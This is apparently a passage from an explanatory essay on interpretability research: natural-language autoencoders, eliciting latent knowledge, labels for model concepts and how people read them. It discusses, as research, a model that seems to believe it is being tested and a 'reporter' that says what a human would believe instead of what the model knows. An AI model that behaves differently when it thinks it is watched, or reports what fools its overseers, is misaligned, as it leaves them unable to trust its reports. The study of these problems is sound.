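In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made descriptions of a model's internal states more useful by drawing on several layers and positions in the text, and they reduced the number of false claims. They tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, or expose something the model had made up. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with further training, so developers can't rely on longer training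 to make the descriptions more informative.

The wording of a description may go further than the evidence even when an independent experiment supports it. Šekrst and Geld discuss descriptions saying that Claude believed it was being tested. The frequency of these descriptions changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or altered the activations. But the underlying state might instead represent how artificial the prompt looks, which would produce the same changes. A developer who reads "the model thinks this is a test" would expect different behavior in a realistic test than one who reads "this prompt looks artificial."

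### The answer a person would give

Better labels can't always fix a tool that reports on a model's knowledge, because people can only supply labels that they believe. Paul Christiano and others described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined training a "reporter" to answer questions about what a model knows. People would check its answers in easy cases and hope it would also be truthful in cases too hard for them to check.

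Suppose the file assistant's developer trains a reporter to answer "Are the videos backed up?" One reporter could read the answer from what the assistant has detected about the backup. Another could predict what a person looking at the screen would say. If the screen is right in every training example, both reporters would answer every example correctly. Later, the screen shows a green tick, but the assistant has detected that the backup is corrupt. The first reporter would answer no and the second yes. More training examples of the same kind would not distinguish them, and if a few labels were wrong because the screen had misled the labeller, training would favour the second.

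The probes that learned Alice's opinion are a simple case of the same failure. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that work without labels to have trouble separating a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. Developers can make the second reporter less likely by including cases where they know the truth but a typical user would be fooled. This helps if someone can find such cases, but it does not determine what the reporter will do when the developers would be fooled too.

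### Concepts without a word

The reporter example assumes the assistant has a concept that matches "backed up". A model may instead use a concept that no human word fits. For example, the assistant might track a mixture of a file's age, its folder and how its owner tends to name things, because this predicts which files people delete. Someone labelling this feature might call it "unwanted files", the nearest English phrase. The label would fit most of the time but would be wrong for an old, badly named wedding video.

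Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for concepts that people and machines don't share. They see interpretability as a problem of communicating across that difference. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a model one new word that controls the length of its replies and another that makes them more varied.

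The demonstration shows that a model can learn a new word, but it used length and variety, which people already understand. Teaching people a machine concept would be harder. They would probably learn it from examples, which could fit several meanings, just as the training examples for a truth probe do. Two people might agree on every example and still apply the word differently to a new case. A description would help if ordinary words could express the concept, but then the new word would be mainly an abbreviation. It could still be useful, since scientists often coin terms for things they could describe at length, and a new word at least doesn't bring the everyday associations of "belief" or "lying".

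### How people read the labels

Researchers have measured how well labels match a feature's responses, how accurately activations can be rebuilt from descriptions, and how much the descriptions help other AI models. None of the studies described here tested whether people understand a label the way its writer meant it. We can only infer that a label that works for an AI judge will also work for a human reader.

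Even simple labels can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether the label "years between 2000 and 2003" included 2000 and 2003. They assumed it did, and remarked that "the explanations often need their own explanations." A label such as "deception" is much more ambiguous, partly because it may or may not cover fiction, jokes and misleading truths.

Survey researchers' methods would suit this problem. The person or model that wrote a label could sort a set of passages by whether the label applies, and several readers could sort the same passages without seeing the writer's choices. If the readers' choices differed from the writer's, a clearer label might help. If they all agreed but the feature responded to different passages, the label would describe the feature incorrectly even though the readers had understood it.
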